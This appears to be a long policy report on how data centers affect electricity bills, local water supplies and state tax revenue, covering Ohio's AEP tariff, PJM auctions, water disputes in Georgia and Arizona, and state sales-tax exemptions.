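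With a four-year startup period, the data center can't leave under this clause until the end of year nine, when three years remain on its 12-year contract. It then owes an exit fee of three years of minimum charges, or $153 million at the same rate, which is about what it would have paid by staying.

The deposit could be even larger. Half the minimum charges for the eight years after startup, which total $408 million, is $204 million, and the startup years would add to that. But a company does not have to post the deposit if it has a credit rating of at least A- from S&P and A3 from Moody's and holds cash worth more than ten times the deposit. PUCO also lets a financial sponsor that co-signs the contract meet the requirement. The deposit rule therefore probably affects smaller developers more than the richest technology companies.

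The Ohio Energy Group, a group of industrial customers that supported the tariff, pointed out that a data center with an accurate forecast pays the same as any comparable large customer. The tariff's rate is no higher for data centers, but those that reserve too much capacity pay extra. Because transmission lines can last for decades, a data center that leaves after 12 years may leave some of their cost unpaid.

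### The companies' rival proposal

Microsoft, Google, Amazon's data center subsidiary and the Data Center Coalition supported a different settlement, according to PUCO (2025). It would have covered all customers above 50 MW, including factories, but only at sites where AEP Ohio could prove it was short of transmission capacity.

The minimum payments in the two proposals were similar. Under the rival settlement, the 500 MW customer would have owed charges on 375 to 425 MW, depending on the length of its contract. The Data Center Coalition acknowledged that the two proposals differed in degree. By then, the companies had largely accepted long contracts and minimum payments, and were arguing mainly about which customers and locations the terms should apply to.

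Opponents argued that a tariff for data centers alone was illegal discrimination. They noted that AEP Ohio's sister company in Indiana had agreed to terms for all large customers, so Ohio didn't need to single out data centers. PUCO answered that Ohio law allows different treatment when it has a reasonable basis. Data centers run at close to full power all day, and because so many belong to one industry, a slump or a breakthrough in efficiency could reduce demand at many sites at once.

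That reasoning is persuasive for central Ohio, where data centers accounted for almost all of the growth. It would be weaker where a single factory needed as much power as a data center. The dispute later reached the Ohio Supreme Court, where in March 2026 the state's consumer advocate filed a brief defending the tariff, as Scioto Post reported in *Battle at the Supreme Court* (2026).

### What happened to the queue

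Developers dropped most of their requests once they had to commit money. Of the more than 30,000 MW originally requested, they paid for studies of about 13,000 MW at 36 sites. By February 2026 they had signed contracts for 5,642 MW, less than a fifth of the original total, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*.

AEP Ohio said the tariff had filtered out speculative projects, as intended. The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026) reported that critics were unconvinced. The drop shows that most developers were unwilling to sign on these terms, but not how many had serious plans and took them to another utility.

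The original queue was also a poor measure of demand, because developers could join it without signing an agreement. Later forecasts were also too high. In September 2025, AEP Ohio's parent company, AEP (2025), gave PJM a long-term forecast of 11.1 gigawatts of new data center load in AEP Ohio's territory, calculated as 85% of the load in the study requests. Five months later, developers had signed for about half that amount.

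PUCO's staff found further errors when they reviewed AEP Ohio's transmission charges, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Utility spin is cheap. The consequences are not* (2026). The association said the utility had counted some data center demand more than once and had since accepted corrected figures. The association was not neutral, since it had supported the companies' rival settlement, but its complaint shows a limit of the tariff. Minimum payments give developers a reason to forecast carefully, but they don't remove the need to check the utility's calculations.

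The tariff also came too late for most of the data centers. Before the tariff took effect, AEP Ohio had already signed contracts for 12,219 MW, about two-thirds of the total now under contract. Those customers keep their old terms unless they expand substantially, although the utility has said this could change in a pending rate case.

### Costs a utility tariff can't reach

A tariff like AEP Ohio's covers the cost of connecting a data center and delivering power to it, but not the higher prices that other customers pay when new demand makes power scarce. Those higher prices made up 68% of the added cost to households in the Texas model by Zhou and colleagues.

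AEP Ohio buys electricity at auction for customers who haven't chosen their own supplier. In a 2026 order, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) said it had ensured that the cost of supplying a data center on this default rate would not affect the other customers on it. But the order can't lower the market price that all of them pay.

Some transmission costs also fall outside the tariff. Two organizations that supply cooperatives and municipal utilities, Buckeye Power and American Municipal Power, warned PUCO that their customers could still pay for lines that data centers never used. The tariff did not guarantee that minimum payments and exit fees would reduce the regional transmission charges. PUCO declined to consider the problem because it has no authority over wholesale costs.

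FERC, the federal energy regulator, does have that authority. In June 2026 it told grid operators to fix their rules on data centers, but it did not go as far as the Trump administration wanted (Sorg and Paullin, *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, 2026). Consumer advocates from five states objected that FERC's order for PJM did not settle who should pay for upgrades to the wider transmission network (Howland, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*, 2026).

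### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

On March 4, 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House, guaranteeing that their data centers would not raise household electricity costs.

Under the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), the companies will "build, bring, or buy" new generation to meet their needs and pay for all the new power lines and other delivery equipment. They will also negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and pay those rates whether or not they use the electricity. The law firm Perkins Coie interprets the generation promise as a commitment to add new supply rather than compete with other customers for existing power. The companies also agreed to make backup generators available to the grid in emergencies, according to TechInformed.

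The proclamation calls these promises national policy, but it sets no penalties or deadlines and assigns no agency to check compliance. The negotiations over rates are voluntary. A utility can hold a company to its promise only once the promise is in a contract or a tariff, as it is for delivery costs in Ohio. The pledge also doesn't cover developers that didn't sign it, including many that build data centers and rent them to others.

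Joseph Bowring, the head of PJM's market monitor, told Utility Dive that the companies can't keep the pledge under PJM's current rules because every customer in its capacity auction pays the same price. In the earlier example grid, 4 gigawatts of data centers raise that price from $100 to $300 per megawatt-day. The data centers pay their own capacity bill of $438 million a year in full, but the higher price costs the other customers an extra $7.3 billion a year. A separate rate between a data center and its local utility can't prevent that.

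### The market monitor's alternative

Under the monitor's plan, data centers would bring their own new generation or get their capacity through a separate auction, with 15-year contracts. Bowring told Utility Dive that a separate auction was the only way for the companies to do what they had promised.

In the example, PJM would buy capacity for existing customers at $100 in the main auction. Data centers would buy their 4 gigawatts separately at $300. Their bill would still be $438 million, but the $7.3 billion increase for everyone else would disappear. A real separate auction could cost data centers more than they pay now, because building new plants may require a price above PJM's current cap.

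The plan works only if the supply is new. If data centers signed contracts with cheap existing plants, those plants would leave the main auction, and PJM would have to replace them with more expensive ones. Other customers would then face much the same increase as before.

The 15-year contracts would make new plants easier to finance than PJM's one-year prices do. Plant owners and data centers would share the risk of a failed project, so the plant owners would probably ask for large deposits. The main drawback for data centers is that the power plant might not be ready until long after the building.

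A separate auction would deal directly with the capacity price, which no local tariff can do, but it would not remove every effect on bills. New gas plants would still compete with older ones for fuel, and data centers might still need new transmission lines.

### PJM's backstop auction

PJM has proposed a one-time "backstop" auction to buy the power supply it failed to obtain in its regular auction. The Trump administration and the governors of all 13 PJM states had called for emergency action in January. PJM's staff first proposed buying about 6.8 gigawatts, the size of the shortfall.

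The backstop resembles the monitor's plan but differs on who would have to pay. In the version that won the most support from PJM's members, utilities and other suppliers would ask PJM to buy a certain amount of capacity for them, and data centers might be able to do so too. If a utility buys capacity for a data center that never opens, its other customers could still have to pay for it. PJM acknowledged this when it filed the plan on July 31. It said the plan's success depended on states protecting their retail customers, as Howland reported in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (2026).

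PJM had planned to take offers from September 30 to October 21, but it postponed the auction after FERC approved only part of the plan and raised concerns about how PJM would divide the costs. In *Energy Department Supports FERC's Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026), the Department of Energy backed FERC and urged PJM to make large customers pay for the new generation they need. The department called this consistent with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. If PJM revises its terms accordingly, FERC's order could make part of that voluntary pledge binding.

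By early November PJM had revised its plan for the auction. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said PJM might buy as little as 630 MW, less than a tenth of its original target, because utilities had lowered their forecasts of large loads (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*).

Utilities may have lowered their forecasts because they had dropped doubtful projects, much as AEP Ohio did, or because they didn't want to be responsible for the cost. In the second case, a smaller auction would protect customers from paying for unneeded plants but leave PJM short of power if the data centers arrived anyway.

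### Cutting off data centers first

PJM's other plan would have let new data centers connect without bringing new power supply. In return, they would have lost power first when the grid ran short (Marcellus Drilling News, *Strike Two*, 2026). A data center could prepare for this, known as curtailment, by installing backup generators or moving some of its computing to another site.

Shortages usually last only a small part of the year, so the idea could avoid the need for power plants that would rarely run. But household savings depend on PJM excluding those data centers when it decides how much capacity to buy. The data centers would still need transmission lines for the rest of the year, as PUCO pointed out when companies in the Ohio case said they could cut their use at peak times.

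FERC rejected most of the curtailment plan in October and kept two small parts. It said the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, 2026).

Together with PUCO's decision, this leaves states able to set terms for individual data centers but not to control wholesale prices. FERC oversees those prices but won't let PJM take over the states' role. The discrimination objection could also threaten the monitor's separate auction, which would treat data centers differently from other customers.

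### Gas plants beside the data center

A data center can avoid some of these disputes by generating its own electricity on site, often with natural gas. If it never draws power from the grid, it needs no capacity from PJM and no new transmission lines. In the Texas model, allowing gas plants next to data centers reduced the added cost to households by 44%.

Most of that benefit depends on how little the data center needs the grid. A data center that uses the grid as a backup when its own plant breaks down or needs maintenance still needs lines big enough to serve it. For this reason, Buckeye Power and American Municipal Power argued in Ohio that on-site generation would not reduce transmission costs. AEP Ohio's tariff requires equipment that can instantly cut the data center's demand by at least the amount its own plant was supplying. Without it, the failure of a 500 MW plant could suddenly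 put another 500 MW of demand on the grid. A data center that builds a plant after signing its contract still owes AEP Ohio the minimum payment.

Neighbors would be exposed to exhaust from the gas plants, which emit carbon dioxide and nitrogen oxides. Nitrogen oxides contribute to smog and fine particles that can damage the lungs. A 500 MW plant that ran all year and emitted 0.1 pounds of nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour would release about 219 tons a year, far above the five tons at which Utah requires an air permit. The actual amount depends on the type of turbine and its pollution controls, and people's exposure also depends on the wind and how close they live.

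Some of that pollution would occur even if the data center used the grid, since other gas plants might run more to supply it. An on-site plant concentrates the pollution near the data center, while customers across the region share the savings on electricity. A town that accepts such a plant to protect household bills may therefore give residents a stronger reason to object to the noise and air pollution. The monitor's plan allows the new plant to be built elsewhere, but another community would then have the same problem.

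## How much water data centers take, and from whom

Data centers account for a small share of US water use, but a large one that cools by evaporation can need more water on a hot day than a small utility can spare. The risk to a town depends mostly on the cooling system and the utility's spare capacity, and residents often can't get figures for either.

### How cooling uses water

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center turns into heat, which the operator has to move outdoors.

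| Method | How the heat leaves | Water use | Electricity use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaporative cooling | Warm water runs through a tower, where part of it evaporates | High | Low |
| Dry cooling | Fans blow outside air over sealed pipes, often with help from refrigeration machines called chillers | Almost none | Higher, especially in hot weather |
| Closed-loop cooling | The same liquid circulates past the servers, then gives up its heat to a tower or to dry coolers | High with a tower, low with dry coolers | Depends on the same choice |

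A developer who promises a closed loop has therefore not yet told the town how much water the site will use.

Dry cooling uses less water but more electricity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Water* (2026). The extra electricity cancels part of the water saving because many power plants also evaporate water. If dry cooling added 10 MW to the demand of a 100 MW site, a power plant that evaporates one liter per kilowatt-hour would evaporate about 63,000 more gallons a day. The site would avoid evaporating up to 900,000 gallons a day.

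Dry coolers also use the most electricity on the hottest days, when demand on the grid is near its peak. A town that requires dry cooling to protect its water therefore adds a little to the region's peak demand, on which PJM bases its capacity charges.

### What 5 million gallons a day would take

News stories often report that a data center can use up to 5 million gallons of water a day. *US citizens are ramping up pressure on data centers* (Kubersky, 2026) compared that to the water use of a city of 50,000 people.

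Water-use figures can be checked against the heat a data center produces. Evaporating a liter of water absorbs about 0.68 kWh of heat, so removing one kilowatt-hour takes about 1.5 liters. A 100 MW site produces 2.4 million kWh of heat a day. If it relied entirely on evaporation, it would use about 3.5 million liters a day, or a little over 0.9 million gallons.

The utility has to supply more than that. Evaporation leaves minerals behind, so the operator regularly flushes out some of the water and replaces it. If a quarter of the supply goes to flushing, the 100 MW site needs about 1.2 million gallons a day.

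At these rates, a data center running at 400 to 540 MW around the clock and cooled entirely by evaporation would need 5 million gallons a day. Some planned campuses are larger than that, so the figure is possible, but it is not typical. American data centers directly consumed 66 billion liters of water in 2023, according to the Environmental Law Institute's *AI's Cooling Problem* (2025), and used about 176 billion kWh of electricity. That is less than 0.4 liters per kilowatt-hour, about a quarter of what full evaporation would require. At this average rate, a 100 MW site would use about 240,000 gallons a day, and a site would have to run at about 2,100 MW to use 5 million.

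Google's campus in The Dalles, Oregon, a city of about 16,000, is one of the few data centers with public figures for water use. It used nearly 40% of the city's water in 2025. That was about 550 million gallons, or 1.5 million a day, according to *When a Tech Giant Moves to Town, Who's Left High and Dry?*, a feature from the journalism program at Goldsmiths, University of London.

Google's agreement with the Western Virginia Water Authority starts at 2 million gallons a day. Google can later request a total of 8 million, if the utility can still meet everyone else's needs. The utility treats 21 million gallons a day for all its customers (Western Virginia Water Authority, 2026).

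### National totals and the Texas estimate

Estimates of data centers' water use can differ by a factor of ten because they measure different things. Withdrawn water is everything taken from a river, aquifer or pipe, while consumed water is the part that doesn't return, mostly because it evaporates. Direct use happens at the data center, and indirect use happens mainly at the power plants that supply its electricity.

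The most commonly cited national figure is that data centers directly consumed 17.4 billion gallons of water in 2023, about three times as much as in 2014. *America’s data centers are thirsty. Rural towns are paying the price* (Gioino, 2026) cites a federal projection of 38 to 73 billion gallons by 2028.

Gioino also cites a Houston Advanced Research Center estimate that data centers in Texas alone would use 49 billion gallons of water in 2025 and up to 399 billion by 2030. The estimate must include more than the water data centers consume directly, most likely water used by power plants. The roughly 8 gigawatts of data centers that Zhou and colleagues counted as operating in Texas would evaporate about 27 billion gallons a year, even if they ran at full power and used only evaporative cooling. On the same assumptions, all 38.9 gigawatts of existing and announced projects in that study would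 evaporate about 132 billion.

Jim Walsh of Food & Water Watch said in The Intercept's *The Race to Build AI Data Centers* that data centers use hundreds of billions of gallons of water a year. He was probably using the same broader count.

A town worried about its own water system needs the direct figure, while a state planning for drought needs the total. But the indirect part may come from rivers far from the data center, and its size depends on the type of power plant, since wind and solar power need almost no water.

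Data centers' direct water use must be well below the 2% of national consumption that the Congressional Research Service reports. The agency's own total for that use is 17 billion gallons, which would be 2% only if the whole country consumed 850 billion gallons a year. Tucson, Arizona, alone has an assured supply of 166,000 acre-feet, or 54 billion gallons, according to *Tucson Receives AWS Designation from ADWR* from WRRC, a water research center at the University of Arizona. The country must consume far more than 16 times the supply of one mid-sized city.

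Farms use far more water than cities do, which makes data centers' share of national water use look even smaller. In Tucson Weekly's *'No Extra Water'* (2026), researchers said that data centers did not cause the shortage behind Arizona's Colorado River cuts, though they found it hard to determine how much water each site uses.

### Why one site can strain a local system

A single large data center can strain a local water utility even though data centers use a small share of the nation's water. Public water systems supply an estimated 97% of the water that data centers use on site. These systems must build enough pumps, pipes and treatment plants for the day of highest demand, which usually comes in hot weather. Evaporative cooling also needs the most water in the hottest hours and months, according to the Congressional Research Service.

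The water utility in Fayette County, Georgia, produces an average of 17.3 million gallons a day and has a permit for 22.8 million, which leaves 5.5 million to spare. A 500 MW data center that relied on evaporative cooling would need about 6.2 million gallons a day, including water for flushing the cooling system. A utility with that much spare capacity would run short even before residents began watering their lawns in summer.

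Annual totals can hide how much water a data center needs at its peak. Some data centers cool with outside air for most of the year and evaporate water only in hot weather. A 100 MW site might average 240,000 gallons a day over the year but need nearly four times as much on the hottest day. The utility has to be able to supply that peak, and other customers will pay for the larger pipes and pumps if the data center doesn't.

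The Guardian's US edition found in June 2026 that about two-thirds of planned data centers were in areas that had been among the driest in the country over the previous year, as Goldsmiths reported. The analysis supports opponents' concern about location, but a year of drought doesn't mean an area is permanently short of water. The analysis also doesn't measure how much water the sites would take, and a dry-cooled data center in a desert may use less than an evaporatively cooled one in a rainy state.

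Some neighbors worry about their wells rather than the public supply. Families near a Meta data center in Newton County, Georgia, reported sediment in their water and had to haul in water. Meta told Gioino that a study it commissioned found no connection to the data center.

### Fayette County, Georgia: 29 million gallons

The data center company QTS, owned by the private equity firm Blackstone, is building a 615-acre campus in Fayetteville, about 20 miles south of Atlanta. In 2025, after a complaint about low water pressure in a nearby subdivision, the county utility found that it had not been billing for two large connections at the site.

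On May 15, 2025, Vanessa Tigert, director of the county water system, billed QTS $147,474 for more than 29 million gallons of water. She wrote in a letter to the company that the utility had not known about or inspected one of the meters, and that QTS had used far more than the peak volume staff approved during planning.

The public learned of the letter about a year later, when James Clifton, a lawyer running for the county commission, obtained it through a records request and posted it on Facebook. *Georgia residents seethe over 30M gallons of missing water* (Skibell, 2026) then brought the story to a national audience.

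Fayette County's *Water Committee Agenda* (2025), dated the day before Tigert's letter, helps explain why some residents mistakenly thought QTS had used all that water in one month. It lists QTS as the largest customer for April 2025, with 30,195,982 gallons. According to a footnote, the county had billed QTS for water its meters had failed to record since July 2024.

Accounts still differ on the period the 29 million gallons covers. Tigert told Skibell it was probably about four months, QTS told Gioino it was roughly a year, and the county document gives nine months. Over nine months, the total averages about 106,000 gallons a day, or 0.6% of what the utility produces. Over four months, it would be 1.4%.

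County leaders later disowned much of the letter. Steve Rapson, the county administrator, said in The Citizen's *Behind Fayette's QTS Water Controversy* that staff had inspected the meter and wrongly believed the new electronic system was reading it. He also said the person who complained about water pressure had a problem with a private well. Tigert admitted to Skibell that she "may have hit 'send' too soon."

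The county has an interest in defending QTS, which will bring in a lot of property tax. But the 2025 agenda, which the county printed long before the controversy, supports the billing explanation. The agenda doesn't settle whether staff inspected the meter. The county installed pressure monitors only after the complaint, so their normal readings can't rule out an earlier problem.

QTS said it had used the water for construction, including concrete and dust control, and had stayed within its approved estimates. It promises closed-loop cooling that consumes no water. Each finished building would use about as much water as four households, mainly in bathrooms and kitchens, so all 13 would use about as much as 52 households.

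Construction may last another three to five years, however, with up to 8,000 workers on site. In a letter to the editor of The Citizen, a resident complained that the promises about closed-loop cooling had left out the water used during construction. The objection is fair, even if QTS's figures for the finished campus are right.

QTS paid the bill, and the county connected the meters to its new system and did not fine the company. "They're our largest customer, and we have to be partners," Tigert said. Fayette County's *Facts about the QTS Fayetteville Data Center Campus Project* (2026) says QTS paid a construction rate of $6.46 per 1,000 gallons, twice the normal price. At that rate, 29 million gallons would cost about $187,000, which is more than the $147,474 charge. The county's statement doesn't explain the difference.

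Drought made residents angrier. The Fayette County Water System had asked customers to voluntarily limit outdoor watering to two days a week, though Clifton said it had told people to stop watering their lawns while QTS drained the supply. In April 2026, around the time the letter surfaced, Fayetteville's city council banned new data centers citywide.

### Tucson, Arizona: two acre-feet

The dispute in Tucson involved much less water, but the city had refused to supply any. The developer Beale Infrastructure had proposed a data center complex called Project Blue just outside the city limits. Beale planned to use drinking water for two years and then switch to treated wastewater from an 18-mile pipeline that it would pay for, according to Rose Law Group Reporter's *Ways Project Blue might find water despite Tucson veto*.

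In August 2025, the city council voted unanimously against annexing the site, partly because of concerns about water. Amazon, the expected tenant, later withdrew. Beale bought the land from Pima County and went ahead with the project.

The following spring, a resident asked a council office whether crews were spraying city water to control dust at the site. Staff found that Beale's contractor, Ames Construction, had obtained a meter for a hydrant inside the city's service area and trucked the water to Project Blue. The city revoked the meter on April 24, 2026, according to Tucson Spotlight's *Tucson pulls water access from Project Blue data center*.

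On May 4, City Manager Timothy Thomure wrote to Beale that the city would provide no resources for the project. He demanded that Beale replace the two acre-feet of drinking water its contractor had used (about 650,000 gallons, or what six or seven households use in a year).

Beale replied that the city had issued a permit and that Ames, the contractor, had followed standard procedure. A city spokesman told the Arizona Daily Star that the document was only an application for a meter, and that Ames had not made clear it would take the water outside the service area. The accounts are partly compatible, since Ames could have followed the application process without disclosing where the water would go. KGUN 9's *Tucson changes water access rules after Project Blue water use* reported that the city then added a question about location to its form.

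Beale said it would use non-drinking water from another source. In July, a Tucson recycling business stopped supplying water to the construction crews after a public backlash, according to Cree (2026), *Tucson business halts water sales to Project Blue contractor*.

Project Blue now has its own wells. Kunichoff (2026) reported in *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply* that state permits let the wells' owner pump up to 96 acre-feet (31 million gallons) of groundwater a year. Beale expects to finish the first phase by the end of 2028.

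Project Blue's permits allow an average of 86,000 gallons of water a day, enough to cool only about 9 MW by evaporation. A large campus would need dry cooling or more water. Tucson withheld its own water but could not stop the project, which will now use groundwater instead of the treated wastewater originally planned. The Watershed Management Group had warned in *Protect Our Water Future, What You Can Do About Project Blue* (2025) that any well would draw down the local supply.

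### Lochbuie, Colorado: acting before a project arrives

Lochbuie passed a five-year moratorium on AI data centers mainly to protect its water. Its mayor, Jamie Jeffrey, wrote in *My Town Passed a Data Center Moratorium. Yours Can, Too* (Jeffrey, 2026) that Colorado depends on mountain snow and an overused river system. Residents also complained about noise, pollution and the small number of permanent jobs. The essay mentions no proposed data center in Lochbuie.

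Jeffrey argued that one large data center could use as much water as the whole town. His essay links to the Congressional Research Service report, which cites an estimate that a 100 MW site directly consumes as much water as 2,600 households. At about 300 gallons per household, that would be 780,000 gallons a day, close to the maximum for an evaporative site of that size and more than three times the national average. The comparison is reasonable for evaporative cooling but not for dry cooling, which the moratorium also blocks. A limit on water use would have addressed the town's main concern more directly, though not the noise.

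A town can't protect a shared water source alone. After Lochbuie acted, a developer proposed a data center in neighboring Brighton. The developer withdrew after residents objected, and Brighton's council advanced its own one-year moratorium.

Utilities can sometimes pause new service to data centers. In April, staff at YCUA (2026), which provides water and sewer service in the Ypsilanti area of Michigan, asked its board to approve such a moratorium. In many states, though, a public water system must serve customers in its area if it has enough water and capacity.

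### Why residents can't see the figures

Utilities usually report water use for all their customers combined, so their figures don't show how much a single data center uses. The contract between a utility and a data center may also restrict what either can disclose. Sites with their own wells often have fewer reporting requirements. The federal government has never systematically measured data centers' water use, and it stopped publishing separate estimates for commercial withdrawals after 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service.

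Google's water use in The Dalles became public only after a 13-month legal fight. The city sued to keep The Oregonian newspaper from getting the records, arguing that they were a trade secret, and Google paid for the lawsuit. Under a 2022 settlement, the city releases the figures every year.

Undisclosed water use isn't always heavy. In Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, an environmental group had to sue the local government for records on a Microsoft data center. The records showed that the center would need more than 8 million gallons a year, according to Goldsmiths. That is only about 22,000 gallons a day. Earlier disclosure might have calmed some residents. In March 2026, Microsoft stopped using nondisclosure agreements with local governments, Kubersky reported.

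States have taken different approaches to tracking data centers' water use. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required data centers to give water suppliers estimates and annual reports of their water use. Texas has ordered a survey of data centers' energy and water use, due by the end of 2026. ITIF, a technology think tank that wants more data centers built, calls on states in *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026) to require standard disclosures for each site and local reviews for large projects.

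The disputes in Georgia and Arizona suggest that a town needs to know a data center's peak daily demand, where the water will come from and how much water construction will use, as well as the annual total.

### What reclaimed water can and can't solve

Reclaimed water is wastewater that a utility has treated for another use. Cooling with it leaves more drinking water for residents, which is its main advantage in a dry region. But the supply is limited, and there may already be demand for it from farms, parks or other industries. Reclaimed water also needs separate pipes, and sometimes more treatment to keep minerals from damaging the data center's equipment.

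Evaporation still removes the water from the local system. If a city normally returns its treated wastewater to a river, people and wildlife downstream lose whatever the data center evaporates. In September, water planners around Atlanta discussed how data centers affect river flows (Ritchie, 2026, *Georgia officials discuss water use amid data center growth*). If the wastewater would otherwise flow into the sea, using it for cooling takes less water from others.

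Wastewater is still a problem when a data center uses reclaimed water. Evaporation concentrates the minerals and pollutants already in the water, and operators may add chemicals to prevent corrosion and bacteria. Most data centers send this wastewater to a public treatment plant. Some plants report trouble with sudden large discharges, especially when operators clean and flush new cooling systems. A closed loop with dry coolers avoids most of the routine discharge, but the operator still has to clean and flush it before the building opens.

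## Tax breaks for data centers and what localities get in return

Tax revenue is the usual argument for accepting a data center's demands on power and water, but states and localities often give up much of that revenue to attract one. Sales-tax exemptions now cost Texas and Virginia more than $1 billion a year each, many times what officials had forecast. A host county can still benefit substantially, because the state bears most of the cost of the exemption while the county collects the property tax.

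### The main incentives

| Incentive | Who grants it | Who loses the money |
|---|---|---|
| Sales-tax exemption on servers and other equipment | The state | The state, and sometimes counties with their own sales tax |
| Property-tax abatement, a cut in the tax on land, buildings or equipment | City, county or township | Mostly the government that grants it, and in some states the schools |
| Payment in lieu of taxes, a negotiated sum that replaces the normal bill | City or county | The same government, if the payment is smaller than the tax |
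| Discounted public land | The city, county or agency that owns it | The owner, which gives up part of the market price |

Thirty-eight states offer tax incentives specifically for data centers, News From The States reported. Most are sales-tax exemptions with minimum requirements for jobs and investment. To qualify in Texas, a data center must be larger than 100,000 square feet, and its owner must invest $200 million over five years and create 20 well-paid jobs, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The owner then pays no state sales tax, normally 6.25%, on servers, software, cooling systems, generators or electricity for up to 15 years. Cities have no vote on the exemption. In Ohio, the exemption also covers county sales taxes, so a state board can waive taxes that a county would have collected.

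Cities and counties negotiate property-tax abatements site by site. A Texas city or county can waive up to 100% of the tax on new construction for up to 10 years, but school districts can't, according to Compute Law Blog. In April, Guadalupe County, Texas, approved an abatement worth an estimated $500 million for CloudBurst's planned $14.5 billion campus, The Real Deal (2026) reported. In Saline Township, Michigan, the developer received about a ninth of the $147 million break it requested, Gardner (2026) reported in *Massive data center wins local tax break*.

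Google offered Osage County, Oklahoma, a few hundred thousand dollars a year as a payment in lieu of taxes, a county commissioner told Spotlight PA (2026). The commissioners objected. The city of Sand Springs, which annexed the site, negotiated its own tax agreements with the company.

A company can also change which government it negotiates with. Google negotiated for months with Linn County, Iowa, then told the small city of Palo that it wanted to build on the same site after the city annexed it. Iowa Public Radio (2026) reported that the sudden switch made residents uneasy.

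Discounted land is harder to spot than a tax break because the loss doesn't appear in a tax budget. A city that sells a $10 million site for a nominal price gives up as much as one that waives $10 million in taxes.

### Two cities in Iowa

In January 2025, the Cedar Rapids city council approved an agreement with QTS, the company behind the Fayetteville campus in Georgia. QTS would invest at least $750 million and receive a $529 million tax rebate, according to *Cedar Rapids City Council approves data center agreement* (Baranowski, 2025). The Gazette reported that the council had approved tentative terms before the company was named.

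The rebate returns 70% of the tax for 20 years. That implies a total tax bill of about $756 million, and local governments would keep $227 million of it. QTS also agreed to pay an estimated $18 million over 20 years for city projects and nonprofits, according to Corridor Business Journal's *Cedar Rapids council approves development agreement for QTS data center project*. That is about 3% of the rebate.

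The $227 million is a gain for Cedar Rapids if QTS would have gone elsewhere without the rebate, but the deal cost the public $529 million if the company would have come anyway.

Waterloo residents complained that the approval process for Wahawk, a proposed data center, lacked transparency. They also objected to its likely noise and its water and energy use. In response, the council planned public work sessions, according to a meeting summary from Govly. It later approved a 90-day moratorium on new data centers (Krishnan, 2026, *Iowa City Hits Pause on Data Centers*). Public sessions are most useful before a city commits to land or tax terms, because residents can still influence those terms.

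### Why server exemptions keep growing

If a company bought $7 billion of servers for a campus in a state with a 6% sales tax, an exemption would save it $420 million. The state would forgo the tax again each time the company replaced the servers, and data centers typically replace their equipment every three to five years, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Data Centers Won Billions in Tax Breaks. Some States Are Balking*.

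If prices stay the same and the owner replaces the servers every five years, the owner buys three sets in 15 years and the state gives up $1.26 billion in tax revenue. If the owner replaces them every three years, that rises to five sets and $2.1 billion. A warehouse owner, by contrast, spends most of the money once, on the building.

Wisconsin officials forecast that if companies build four planned data center projects, the state will lose $1.5 billion during construction and then hundreds of millions of dollars a year, according to AutoInformed.

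Some agreements also last for decades. Ohio signed one with Amazon in 2014 that could run through 2055, at an estimated cost of $77 million. Zach Schiller of Policy Matters Ohio, a group that opposes the subsidies, told Bloomberg Tax that expansions could raise the cost to 20 times that, or about $1.5 billion.

### What states expected and what they gave up

| State | Earlier figure | Later figure |
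|---|---|---|
| Texas | $130 million, forecast for 2025 | More than $1 billion in 2025 |
| Virginia | About $100 million a year, the initial forecast | $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025 |
| Georgia | $10 million, the cost in 2020 | $625 million a year |
| Ohio | $20 million, the cost in fiscal 2019 | $142 million, forecast for a single year |

The Texas comptroller expects the exemption to cost $3.2 billion over two years. Three years earlier, the same office had forecast about $180 million for the 2027–28 budget. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites a $3.3 billion projection from Good Jobs First, a research group that wants to end the exemptions. That figure probably also covers two years, since the Tribune put the cost for the current year at $1.3 billion or more.

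Good Jobs First says Georgia reports losing at least $1 billion a year to data center tax breaks, well above Bloomberg Tax's figure. The sources may count different taxes or years, but both figures are more than 60 times the 2020 cost.

Virginia's tax exemption for data centers cost $2.7 billion from fiscal 2015 to 2024, including $1 billion in fiscal 2024. The exemption made up 53% of the state's spending on economic incentives, according to a study by the legislature's audit commission reported by JoJack (2025) in *JLARC*.

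The forecasts failed partly because lawmakers wrote the exemptions for smaller data centers that mostly stored files. They also set few limits on cost. Ohio, for instance, has no cap on the number of agreements or the revenue it can forgo, so the cost depends on how much equipment companies buy.

Fourteen states did not report what their data center incentives cost, according to Good Jobs First. On December 1, 2026, Indiana, one of the fourteen, reported $825 million in data center tax breaks, according to Indianapolis Business Journal's *State report details $825M in data center tax breaks* (2026). Even where states publish totals, residents may not be able to see who benefits. The Texas comptroller refused to give the Tribune figures for individual data centers, citing a law that protects competitive business information.

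All these totals assume that companies would have bought the same equipment in the same state even without the tax break. If some would have gone elsewhere, the true loss is smaller.

### Whether the exemption is a subsidy

The National Taxpayers Union argues in *Sound Policies Not Subsidies* (2026) that these exemptions aren't subsidies. It points out that states almost always exempt business equipment from sales tax, because a tax on a machine raises the price of whatever it produces, and customers then pay sales tax on the higher price. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition similarly told the Tribune that states should treat data centers like manufacturers.

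The argument is reasonable for servers but harder to apply to the office equipment and plumbing that the Texas exemption also covers. A neutral rule would exempt small data centers too, but Texas requires a $200 million investment. Even if an exemption is good tax policy, a state still has to find the money elsewhere when the cost grows from $130 million to more than $1 billion.

### Attempts to repeal the exemptions in 2026

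| State | Proposal | Result by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | End the exemption before its 2035 expiration | Lawmakers kept it and added a tax on data centers' electricity use |
| Ohio | End it for future data centers | The governor vetoed repeal in 2025, then halted new applications in May 2026 |
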